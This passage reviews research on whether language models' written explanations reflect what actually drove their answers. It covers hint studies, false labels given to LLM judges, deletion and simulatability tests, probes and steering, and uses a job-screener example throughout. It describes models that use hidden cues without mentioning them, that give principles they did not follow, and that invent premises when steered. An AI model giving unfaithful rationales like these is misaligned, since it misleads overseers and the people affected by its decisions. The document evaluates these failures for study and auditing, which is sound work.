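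Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) established the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. Some prompts included a user's suggested answer, and others included worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). These cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the cue.

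*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with models trained to reason at length before answering. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. These rates are much higher than the earlier one in 426, although the hints and the scoring differed. Much stronger models have since replaced both models, so these rates should not be read as estimates for a screener built today.

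In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested three small models with four to eight billion parameters, hinting at every option of each question in turn. This shows whether a model chose the hinted option because of the hint or would have chosen it anyway, which a single output can't show. The hint was an expert's opinion favouring the option, a formatting tag that marked it as correct, or an earlier answer that the model appeared to have given. The supposed earlier answer changed the most responses and the tag the fewest. The prompt with the earlier answer also told the model to explain its reasoning, which is close to asking for a defence of that answer. A recruiter does something similar by giving a model the score of 40 and asking for reasons.

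Such hints change fewer answers from stronger models, which makes the test less informative because the acknowledgement rate counts only the answers that changed. Suppose a hint changes ten answers in 1,000 and the model acknowledges it in four of them. The rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%. The model's answers to those ten questions were probably uncertain to begin with, so they are weak evidence about its reasoning on other questions. A model that ignores hints from experts could still be influenced by an employment gap without mentioning it.

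The loss of signal probably varies with the task. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment, hints changed fewer answers to algebra problems, which a model can check by calculation, than to common-sense questions. Grading a cover letter is more like answering a common-sense question, so a planted recommendation may still change a strong model's score even when a hint would not change its answer to an algebra problem. The tester has to confirm this for each new model. Counting mentions is also a crude measure, because a rationale can mention the recommendation but include a false statement that it was given no weight.

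### False labels for language-model judges

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) planted causes in a task closer to screening. Five open-weight language models with seven to nine billion parameters served as judges. Each compared two summaries of a document, picked the better one or declared a tie, and explained the verdict. The dataset contains 1,000 summaries on business, literature, mathematics, science and technology. For most comparisons, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they were similar in quality. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92.

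The experiment had five label conditions:

- Blind: the summaries had no labels.
- Truth: one label attributed a summary to a language model, and the other attributed its rival to an older extractive program, which copies sentences from the document.
- Flip: the researchers swapped these labels.
- Placebo: the summaries had credible but uninformative badges.
- Reveal-After: the judge gave a verdict with the swapped labels, then received the supposedly true ones and could revise it.

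When one language model wrote both summaries, even the "true" labels were wrong about one of them. The test is still valid because a good judge should ignore the labels.

In the simplest procedure, the judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. The table shows how many times in 1,000 each judge preferred the first summary.

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
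| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The judges never declared a tie, although the prompt allowed it. Adding labels shifted their verdicts substantially. All five moved towards the first summary under Flip, as they had under Truth, whereas a judge that favoured whichever summary was labelled as a language model's would have switched to the second under Flip. Tapwal and colleagues interpret this in two incompatible ways. Their main text describes negligible anchoring to the false labels, because the measure counts only movement towards the second summary, while their appendix describes strong anchoring towards the first. The counts are better evidence that the labels disturbed the verdicts than that the judges treated the labels as true.

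Reveal-After has a similar problem. Between 76% and 85% of verdicts changed after the researchers revealed the true labels, but these changes don't necessarily show that the judges followed the new labels. Mistral had chosen the first summary all 1,000 times under Flip, and it also did so when it had the true labels from the start. When it changed 76% of its Flip verdicts after the reveal, it therefore moved away from the summary it chose when given the true labels at the start. It may have been responding to the correction itself, as a model sometimes does when a user questions its answer.

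A second procedure had the judges evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. They now declared between 710 and 840 ties without labels but only 71 to 210 with false labels, and most of the lost ties became preferences for the first summary. Tapwal and colleagues call this procedure structured chain-of-thought, but the output format in the published prompt puts the verdict before the explanation. If the judges followed that format, the rationale was grade-first and could not have made the verdict more stable.

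### What the embedding measures can and cannot detect

Tapwal and colleagues also examined explanations whose verdicts did not change between Blind and Flip. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and calculated the distance between the two explanations as

δ = (1 − cos θ) / 2

where θ is the angle between the embeddings. Identical explanations score 0 and opposite ones score 1. The average was between 0.75 and 0.81, which they interpret as substantial rewriting. By this formula, however, 0.75 means a cosine of −0.5, so two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries would have to point in nearly opposite directions. That is implausible enough to suggest an error in the formula or the calculation. Even a correct distance would need a comparison with harmless changes to the prompt, since any change can alter the wording.

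Another score was the share of explanations that were closer to a description of the favoured label than to one of the other label. It was about 0.43 for Mistral, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama and at most 0.10 for the other three. A random split would give 0.5, so these figures do not by themselves show that explanations shifted towards the favoured label. To test for that, the researchers would need the same score for explanations written without labels.

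Neither measure can show that a label caused a particular reason, or that a reason is false. An explanation can be reworded without changing its meaning, for example by praising a summary's fluency in different terms, or it can stay almost identical while omitting the label that decided the verdict. Tapwal and colleagues describe the scores as relative diagnostics that depend on the choice of scorer. They do not report how many explanations mentioned the labels, a count that would have allowed a direct comparison with the hint experiments.

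### Locking the evidence before scoring

The proposed remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, has the judge first write notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support them, without giving a verdict. The notes are then locked, and the judge uses only these notes to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion. The scores are combined with equal weights to produce the verdict, and a one-sentence justification must refer to the notes.

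Verdicts became much steadier. Only 5% to 22% changed after the true labels appeared, and false labels barely altered the counts. Gemma declared 937 ties without labels and 923 with false ones. Across all the judges and the four conditions with published counts, ties made up between 816 and 937 of every 1,000 verdicts. A tie was mostly the right verdict for near-identical summaries, but a judge that always declared a tie would be just as steady and could never identify a better summary. Tapwal and colleagues also compared summaries of clearly different quality, and the judges preferred the language model's summary at least 970 times in 1,000. They do not specify which procedure the judges used, so this result cannot show that judges with locked notes can still pick a winner.

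Locked notes also helped when the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. The share of verdicts favouring the padded summary rose by 4 to 11 percentage points under the simplest procedure, by 9 to 14 with the structured criteria, and by at most 2 with locked notes. Making one summary sound more confident had similar effects. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals for any of these results and tested only summarisation.

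Locking the notes stops the judge from rewriting its evidence to suit a verdict, but the labels can still influence which passages it quotes. The published prompt includes them both when the judge writes its notes and when it scores. Having a separate model score from the notes alone would remove the labels' direct influence on the score, but not their influence on the notes. An employer could delete a planted recommendation before the judge writes any notes, but an employment gap is harder to delete because the model can work it out from the dates of the applicant's jobs.

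## Direct comparisons of written rationales and feature attributions

An employer who has both the payroll paragraph and the bar chart wants to know which is closer to what the screener used. Most planted-cause experiments tested one kind of explanation at a time, on different models and tasks, so comparing their success rates doesn't answer this. Direct comparisons put both kinds through the same test, mainly deletion tests, which remove the evidence an explanation names, or simulatability tests, which check whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's other decisions. The results conflict, and hardly any studies compare SHAP with a joint rationale from the same model.

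### Deletion tests

Suppose the payroll screener rejects an application with probability 0.90, and an explanation attributes the rejection to three lines. A tester deletes those lines, and the probability falls to 0.55. This drop of 0.35 is the explanation's comprehensiveness, and a large value means the screener relied on those lines. The tester then keeps only the three lines and deletes everything else, and the probability is 0.85. The drop of 0.05 from the original 0.90 is the sufficiency score. A small value is better because it means the three lines are nearly enough to produce the decision on their own.

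Many methods rank every word, so the tester has to decide how many to delete. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* averages over 19 cut-offs, from the top 5% of words to the top 95%:

sufficiency = (1/19) Σ [ *M*(*x*) − *M*(*rᵢ*) ]

comprehensiveness = (1/19) Σ [ *M*(*x*) − *M*(*x* \ *rᵢ*) ]

*M* is the probability the model assigns to the correct class, *rᵢ* is the top-ranked 5*i*% of the words, and *x* \ *rᵢ* is the text without those words.

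The main weakness of these tests is that deleting words produces text unlike anything the model was trained on. A screener trained on complete applications may mark down one that lists job titles without dates because it looks unfinished. The change in score then reflects the damage to the text as well as the importance of the deleted words. The score can even move in the wrong direction. If the explanation correctly attributes a low score to having only fourteen months of experience, deleting that line may lower the score further, because the application now shows no experience at all. Replacing the words with blanks or typical values gives different results but has the same problem that SHAP has when it fills in missing features.

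A correct explanation can also fail a deletion test because the application contains the same information twice. If the cover letter also mentions the fourteen months, deleting the line from the CV may not change the grade.

These deletion tests suit SHAP better than written rationales because SHAP also works by leaving features out. To test a written rationale, evaluators first have to turn it into a list of things to delete. They can't do this with a reason like "the overall match to the role is weak", which names no specific feature.

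Testers often delete random passages of the same length as a control. This accounts for the amount of missing text but not for its role in the conversation. For example, deleting a teacher's question removes the context for a pupil's answer, while deleting "okay" has little effect.

### SHAP and sentence lists on classroom transcripts

*From Scoring to Explanations* reports the closest comparison on a task that resembles screening. It uses transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, divided into 6,005 fifteen-minute segments. An expert rated each segment from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback, and 81% of the ratings were between 3 and 5. The researchers trained on 4,775 segments and tested on the other 1,230.

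The researchers compared two families of scoring models. Eight were relatively small pretrained models, such as BERT, which they fine-tuned to output a score. They used SHAP to calculate how much each sentence of a transcript contributed to that score. The other nine were language models prompted with one example transcript for each possible rating. A second prompt asked for the ten sentences that had most influenced the score. For both families, the researchers deleted the top ten sentences one at a time and had the model rescore the transcript after each deletion.

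The two kinds of list shared, on average, only one or two sentences out of ten. Their average overlap, the number of sentences on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.085. The language models tended to pick remarks that a teacher would recognise as feedback, such as "You think it's not a polygon because it has a curved side." SHAP's selections included "1, 2, 3" and "635". This makes SHAP's lists less plausible, but a poorly trained model may well respond to bare numbers.

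The table gives the mean fall in score per deletion for the six models that the researchers also tested with random deletions. The spread is the standard deviation of each model's scores on the test segments.

| Scoring model | Source of the list | Spread of scores | Fall per listed sentence | Fall per random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.41 | 0.0329 | 0.0082 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.28 | 0.0219 | 0.0075 |
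| DeBERTaV3 large | SHAP | 0.16 | 0.0049 | −0.0064 |
| Qwen 3 235B | The model itself | 1.13 | 0.0388 | −0.0036 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The model itself | 1.60 | 0.0174 | −0.0076 |
| Mistral Small | The model itself | 0.77 | 0.0033 | 0.0016 |

The raw shifts don't support the researchers' conclusion that SHAP is "substantially more faithful" than the language models' lists. The largest shift came from a language model, Qwen 3 235B, and the average shift was 0.018 for the eight fine-tuned models and 0.017 for the nine language models. Even for Qwen, deleting all ten sentences lowered the score by only 0.39 points on a scale from 1 to 7.

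The same data also support a better case for SHAP. The fine-tuned models gave nearly every segment a score close to 4, so a small shift was large relative to the usual variation in their scores. Ten deletions moved BERT large's score by 0.8 of its standard deviation, but moved Qwen's by only a third of its own. BERT's shifts also came in the right order, since the first deletion lowered the score by 0.080 and each later one had less effect. Qwen's score fell by 0.031 at the first deletion and by 0.141 at the tenth, which suggests that the model had not ranked its sentences well.

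However, the fine-tuned models had learned very little about feedback. The best, DeBERTaV3 large, had an average error of 0.96 points, the same as guessing the median rating every time. The language models did worse, with errors from 1.02 to 1.98. An explanation can still be faithful to a bad model, but SHAP's success at tracing small variations in scores around 4 may not carry over to a model that scores good teaching higher than poor teaching.

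The measure is also questionable because it keeps the sign of each change. If removing one sentence lowers the score and removing another raises it, the changes cancel out in the average, even if the explanation was right about both sentences. Averaging the absolute changes would have avoided this.

The language models' lists were not joint rationales either. They came from a separate prompt, which gave the model a transcript and a score and described the score as "annotated by an expert", although it was a model's prediction. A language model that followed this description would have listed the sentences a human expert had noticed, and deleting those sentences might not change the model's own score.

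SHAP's strongest result came when the researchers swapped the lists. Deleting the sentences that language models had listed changed the fine-tuned models' scores much less than deleting the sentences that SHAP had listed. This test is fair but easy for SHAP, which had run the fine-tuned models many times, while the language models had no information about them. In the reverse swap, deleting the top sentence from a fine-tuned model's SHAP list often changed a language model's score sharply, although later deletions added little. SHAP may therefore have found some sentences that matter to both kinds of model. Comparing SHAP values for a language model's score with the reasons that the same model wrote alongside it would settle the question for a screener, but that experiment is missing.

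### Evidence that the model chooses itself

Other deletion tests favour the model's own choice of evidence. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2026) had four language models with seven to twelve billion parameters classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and check news articles for signs of forced labour. When a model answered correctly, they asked it which words supported the answer, then masked those words and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell relative to the alternative.

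They compared these words with two attribution methods, neither of them SHAP. One multiplies each input by the gradient. The other, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs. Over the first 5% to 10% of words masked, masking the words the models chose generally produced the steepest fall. The attribution methods often assigned the highest scores to structural tokens, such as the marker that opens a text. A network may depend on such a marker, but every text has one, so it doesn't help explain a particular decision.

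The comparison favored the models, though. They had named words without ranking them, so the researchers tested the masks and ranked the most damaging words first, while the attribution methods had to use their own rankings. When the researchers masked the models' words in random order, the fall was smaller. The models had therefore named a set that contained influential words, but had not identified which mattered most. The researchers also reordered words marked by human annotators in the same way, and the models' words did at least as well. This second comparison is better evidence that the models' choices reflected their own decisions, or at least which words tend to settle such questions.

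Masking words also caused problems with the news articles. As the researchers masked more words, the probability of the correct answer fell and then partly recovered. Brandl and Eberle suggest that removing one phrase can change the meaning of the remaining evidence.

The network in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions* classifies a text and scores every word's relevance to each class in a single pass, with no second prompt. Estimating Shapley values by sampling took hundreds of runs of the model for each explanation. On film reviews, the network scored 0.851 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.827 for the Shapley values, and the two tied on sufficiency. On abstracts of research papers about invasive species, the network did better on comprehensiveness (0.697 to 0.587) but worse on sufficiency (0.088 to −0.012, where lower is better).

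These scores are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they appear. During training, the network makes one copy of the text that keeps the words it scored as relevant and another that removes them. The loss is lower when the first copy leads to the correct class and the second does not. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure nearly the same thing, so the network was in effect trained to do well on them. According to the paper, the objective of Shapley sampling closely matches these tests too. The two methods also explained different classifiers, since the Shapley values came from a standard one, and some classifiers are more sensitive to deletions than others. Still, the result shows that an explanation can do well in a deletion test without coming from a separate procedure.

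### Simulatability and normalised gain

Simulatability avoids holes by using complete cases. An observer reads the payroll application and learns that the screener rejected it. The observer then reads a second application that differs in one or two respects and predicts whether the screener will pass it. Suppose the observer is right about 70% of such pairs without an explanation and 79% with one. The simulatability gain is 0.09. Since the observer could have improved by at most 0.30, the normalised gain is

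(0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30

The explanation has removed 30% of the observer's errors, after subtracting any new errors it caused. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanation made the observer's predictions worse.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this measure to 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They turned records from seven datasets into short descriptions and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether an employee would soon leave or whether a patient had heart disease. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Except in a set of moral dilemmas, the cases were real records, and those in each pair differed in at most two features. Five language models served as the observer, four of which were also among the 18. Hint experiments provide less evidence when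 a strong model ignores the planted hint. This design avoids that problem because such a model still has to change some answers when the facts change.

Every model's explanations helped, with normalised gains ranging from 11% for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. For GPT-5.2, the observers' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalised gain of 35%. Larger models did better within the Qwen family, but there was no clear trend among the commercial models.

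To test whether any sensible explanation would help an observer just as much, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. This is evidence that models have some information about their own decisions that other models lack, although the borrowed explanations still produced 88% to 95% of the gain.

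Part of that shared benefit probably came from correcting the observers' tendency to predict too much change. When the model had given the same answer to both cases, observers without an explanation wrongly predicted a different one 17% to 39% of the time. With explanations, they did so 12% to 20% of the time. Stronger observers made fewer of these errors to begin with and gained less. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose by about 5 points, while the open-weight observers' accuracy rose by 11 or 12.

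In the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, the only external explainers were other language models, which had only the case and the answer to go on. The experiment therefore doesn't establish their claim that external explanation methods cannot replicate the advantage of self-knowledge. They did not test SHAP, which runs the model being explained on many altered cases and so uses information that those explainers lacked.

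They also counted explanations as highly misleading if all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. The rate was about 15% for the smallest model and between 5% and 9% for the larger ones. Some of these cases may have been hard to predict anyway, since a case counted even if the observers would also have been wrong without the explanation. In other cases, the explanation was plainly unfaithful. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

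A rejected applicant should worry about that kind of omission, and it doesn't show up in the average gain. On the moral dilemmas as a whole, the gain was only 6%, and for one Gemma model it was −30%. In the income prediction task, however, misleading explanations were no more common when the two cases differed in race or sex than when they did not. They were more common when the cases differed in education or occupation. The result for race and sex is mildly reassuring, although it doesn't rule out that either affected some answers without appearing in the explanations.

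### Reason-first rationales against attributions

Mayne and colleagues randomized whether the answer or the explanation came first, so their main results don't distinguish the two orders. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared explanations written before and after the answer with feature attributions. Three language models with seven or eight billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. An observer, GPT-5 mini, then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, across 1,204 pairs of questions.

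The attributions came from a variant of SHAP that scores the sentences and words of the passage. A fixed template turned these scores into text, such as a statement that the model relied mainly on a certain sentence. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the observer's rate of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
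| Reason-first rationale | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Grade-first rationale | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Reason-first rationales were the most useful for all three models, and grade-first rationales were much less useful than the sentence attributions. Hong and Roth call the grade-first rationales "post-hoc", but the models were prompted to give the answer and then the explanation in a single output.

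Some of these differences are hard to explain if the test measures knowledge about the model. Adding the top word to the top sentence gave the observer slightly more information but halved the gain for Llama. Rewording the attribution in fluent English removed most of the gain. Changing the observer to DeepSeek-R1 for Llama's answers also reduced the gain from the top sentence from 16.9 to 3.9 points, while reason-first rationales still added 17.9 points.

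A possible reason, judging from the published prompts, is that the observer sees both questions and the model's first answer, but not the passage. An explanation that quotes the passage therefore helps the observer answer the second question, whether or not it describes the model accurately. Even a randomly chosen sentence added 4.5 points for Llama. In one example, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the observer guessed 1890. The rationale mentioned that the passage discussed only an Office of Western Medicine, which any careful reader of the passage could have pointed out, and the observer then correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

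Hong and Roth checked for this by giving the observer one model's reason-first rationale when it predicted another model's answers. The gains, again in percentage points, were nearly as large:

| Rationale written by | Predicting Llama | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

Each model's own rationale worked best for predicting that model's output, but its advantage over the best rationale borrowed from another model was only 0.5 to 1.2 points. Most of the benefit came from information about the passage and the task. A recruiter with the whole application would already have the equivalent information.

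An earlier study by the same researchers, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), found no such advantage for reasoning before answering. It used general-knowledge questions with yes-or-no answers, so there was no passage to quote. With the weaker of two observers, chain-of-thought raised accuracy by 30.2 points on average, and reasons given after the answer raised it by 31.5. With the stronger observer, the figures were 14.9 and 15.6. Mayne and colleagues also found that, for Qwen 3 models, explanations addressed to the user were more helpful than the much longer reasoning that preceded the answer. The large advantage of reason-first rationales in the Wikipedia experiment may therefore be specific to tasks where the reasoning gives the observer facts they lack.

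The earlier study also included 28 human observers. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Gains measured with a language model as the observer may overstate how much people learn from an explanation.

### Edits that change the decision

A tester can ask the model, rather than an observer, for a prediction and then check it. For the payroll application, the tester would ask what small change would have led to a pass, make that change, and run the screener again. The answer is close to what a rejected applicant most wants to know.

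Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between one billion and more than 70 billion parameters. Each model classified a film review, or judged how two sentences were logically related, and then edited the text as little as possible to reverse its own decision. The share of edits that reversed the decision rose with model size (correlation 0.87), by about 12 percentage points per doubling, though this trend must flatten before the share reaches 100%.

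The researchers also asked the model to identify its key reasons before making the edit. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with evidence that human annotators had marked, but they reversed the decision less often. The explanations were therefore more plausible but less faithful. Edits generally worked best when the model made them in the same conversation as its original decision.

A successful edit is limited evidence that a model understands its own decisions, because a large model can succeed using general knowledge. In a film review, for example, changing "dull" to "gripping" would reverse almost any classifier's verdict. The simulatability studies compared each model's explanations with another model's, but Kalyvas and colleagues made no such comparison for edits. An edit can also leave out factors that affected the score. Raising the payroll applicant's experience to five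 years might lift the score from 40 to 75 even if the gap in employment still lowered it by six points. But the employer can rescore the application to confirm that the suggested change would have worked, and the applicant can use that information however the model arrived at it.

### Why the two tests can disagree

Deletion tests and simulatability can rank the same explanations in opposite orders even when the tester makes no mistakes. Suppose one explanation of the payroll rejection highlights the line about fourteen months of experience, and another is that the applicant has less than the three years needed to pass. Both point to the same line, so they get the same result in a deletion test. But only the second lets an observer predict what the screener will do with an applicant who has forty months.

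An attribution can do well in a deletion test and still be useless for predicting what the screener will do. If a screener finds job dates by looking for the heading "Employment history", deleting that heading may sharply lower the score. An explanation that highlights the heading is therefore accurate, but it tells the observer nothing about how the screener will treat the next application, because nearly every application has that heading. The opening marker in Brandl and Eberle's experiment is a similar case.

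The reverse happens when a reason concerns something missing from the application, such as a software certification. The reason may help an observer a great deal, as the rationale about the Office of Eastern Medicine did, but the tester has nothing to delete. The tester could add a certificate instead, but that would be a different test, and the explanation gets no credit on the standard tests.

Simulatability also depends on what the observer already knows. A recruiter who has used the screener for a year may predict its decisions so well that a faithful explanation adds nothing, while a newcomer might gain a lot from the same text. A deletion test doesn't involve an observer, so its result would be the same for both. Simulatability's dependence on the observer is why a general statement about the job, or a passage quoted from Wikipedia, can raise it without being faithful, and why the comparison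 with another model's explanation is important.

The result depends just as much on which related cases are chosen. If few of the second applications differ from the first in their employment gaps, the payroll paragraph can leave out the gap and still get a high normalised gain. SHAP might correctly identify the gap and get no credit for it, even though deleting the dates around the gap would change the score. An employer who suspects that gaps matter has to include pairs of applications that differ only in the gap.

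## Whether the grade is settled before the rationale is written

A reason-first screener writes its rationale before its score, but that order doesn't show when the score was settled. A score of 40 may already have been the likely result before the model wrote the first word about payroll experience. Comparing inputs with outputs gives only indirect evidence of this. Researchers who can measure the model's activations can look for it more directly.

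### Probes and steering

Each layer of a language model produces an activation, a long list of numbers, for every token. Suppose a researcher has 500 applications that a screener passed or rejected after writing its reasons. For each one, the researcher records the activation at the last token before the reasons begin, then averages the activations separately for the two outcomes and subtracts:

*w* = μ(pass) − μ(fail)

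The result is a linear probe. For a new application, the researcher measures how closely the activation points in the direction of *w*. The AUC (also called AUROC) is the chance that an application that later passes gets a higher value than one that later fails. A high AUC means that the activation already contained information about the decision.

That information need not be a decision. The probe might be detecting long experience, which predicts a pass whether or not the model has settled on one. Researchers therefore also steer the model, an approach some of them use to reduce bias. They add a multiple of *w* to the activations while the model writes, and check whether its answer changes:

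*x̃* = *x* + α*w*

Any large enough push can disrupt a model, so they compare the result with the results of same-sized pushes in random directions at right angles to *w*.

### Five small models and four kinds of question

Cox and colleagues applied both techniques to five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from the order of three objects, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. For each task, the researchers built the probe from 500 examples and tested it on another 500. They measured the activation at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning begins.

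They also altered the reasoning behind 50 correct answers from each model on each task. In one test, they replaced it with an ellipsis and had the model answer immediately. In another, they had GPT-5 make small edits so that the reasoning implied the opposite answer without stating it. Apart from the AUC ranges, the figures in the table are averages across the five models.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUC | Answers changed when reasoning removed | Answers changed when reasoning altered |
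|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78% | 80% | 0.99–1.00 | 7% | 68% |
| Logical deduction | 69% | 78% | 0.69–0.88 | 6% | 32% |
| Social norms | 86% | 86% | 0.99–1.00 | 1% | 18% |
| Sports | 72% | 82% | 0.81–0.96 | 24% | 36% |

On anachronisms and social norms, the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly, reasoning barely improved accuracy, and removing the reasoning changed few answers. This pattern would be expected if the models had settled on an answer before reasoning. On logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, the probe predicted answers much less accurately. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models worked out those answers while writing.

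The results for individual models complicate that conclusion. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logical deduction from 65% to 90%, yet the probe worked better on that model than on any other. For Gemma 2 2B, reasoning made no difference and the probe's AUC was only 0.69, perhaps because many of the model's answers were close to guesses. Qwen 2.5 3B had the same AUC, but it gave the same answer in all 50 cases when the researchers removed its reasoning. It may have computed the answer only when it had to give one, or earlier in a form that a linear probe can't detect. A weak probe result is therefore poor evidence that the written reasoning determined the answer.

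The altered reasoning had its largest effect on anachronisms, where the models least needed to reason. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as "held defeasibly", meaning that the model already has an answer but changes it when the text it is given points the other way. If swapping a screener's paragraph for another has a large effect, this shows that a different paragraph could have changed the score. The screener's own paragraph may still have had no influence, because it supported the score the model was already going to give.

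### What the models wrote when steered

In the steering test, Cox and colleagues pushed each model towards the wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly. In every combination of model and task, pushing along *w* flipped more answers than pushing in random directions. The gap was widest for the two largest models, because random pushes disturbed them less.

The steered models usually wrote reasons for the wrong answer. Sometimes they invented a premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other times they stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest". GPT-5 mini classified the texts, and the researchers had it classify a random 200 of them again to check its consistency. The first time, it classified 47 of those 200 as having only a false premise,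 40 as having only a conclusion that didn't follow, 108 as having both faults and 5 as having neither. Its two classifications agreed 81.5% of the time.

The non sequiturs suggest that the answer can change without the text causing the change. But the researchers kept intervening while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have altered the choice of "yes" or "no" directly. Cox and colleagues leave for future work a test that would distinguish between these explanations by stopping the intervention just before the answer.

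These faults would also be easier to find in the experiment than in a screener. The experiment's questions had right answers, so a model defending a wrong one had to write something false or illogical. An application for a payroll job usually contains some facts that favour the applicant and others that don't. A model that is going to give a 40 can cite the short experience, and one that is going to give a 75 can cite the clear cover letter. A recruiter who checked every statement against the résumé would find no error in either rationale.

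### When the answer settles during long reasoning

All five models in that experiment were trained to follow instructions. Many newer models are also trained to reason at length before answering, and Cox and colleagues tried one of these, GPT-OSS 20B. With this model, the probe was considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models work out more of the answer in the text.

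Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied when that happens. They gave GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 4 26B problems in mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. They cut each piece of reasoning off after every sentence and forced the model to answer. If *pᵢ* is the model's confidence in its preferred answer after sentence *i*, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

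*i\** = argmax (*pᵢ* − *pᵢ*₋₁)

The size of the largest rise is better evidence than the existence of a boundary, which proves nothing because some sentence must have the largest rise. In GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to one set of mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS after 43% to 68%.

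Text after the boundary often began with words of doubt or rechecking, but confidence in the answer stayed high. In a screener, a late sentence such as "However, the applicant's volunteer work may be relevant" could make a decision look balanced without affecting it. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to detect the boundary from activations and used it to stop the reasoning early, which cut the text by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

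Their claim that the remaining text has little to no influence is too strong. They changed numbers in GPT-OSS's solutions to hard competition problems, then forced the model to answer again. When they changed half the numbers after the boundary, the model kept its answer in 72% of cases and switched in the other 28%. When they changed half the numbers before the boundary, it kept its answer in only 27%. The comparison also favoured their conclusion, because they deleted everything after the boundary when they changed the earlier numbers, but kept the earlier text intact when they changed the later ones.

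The study also excluded every problem that a model could solve correctly without reasoning, and those where reasoning added little confidence. Its percentages therefore describe only cases in which the model needed to write something, and can't show how often a model has its answer before it starts writing.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured the model's preference at every token, using Qwen3 4B and simple arithmetic. The model had to write five lines and give its verdict in the last one. At each token before the verdict, the researchers calculated

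δ = log *p*(yes) − log *p*(no)

where *p* is the probability that the model would continue with that verdict. They counted the model as committed once δ favoured its eventual answer by at least 2, a probability of about 88%, and never switched back. When the question was whether the sum of four numbers is even, this happened 17 to 20 tokens before the verdict, in responses where the verdict came after 41 to 54. When it was whether one sum is larger than another, the model committed 31 tokens ahead, almost at the start of its response. It was also less accurate on that task, at 84%, and the researchers found eight wrong answers to which it had committed early.

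The studies disagree about what determines when a model commits to an answer. Boppana and colleagues found that it depended on the difficulty of the task. Scalena and colleagues contrast this with their own concurrent results, in which the choice of model mattered more. The arithmetic results suggest that difficulty doesn't always delay commitment, since the model settled sooner on the task where it made mistakes.

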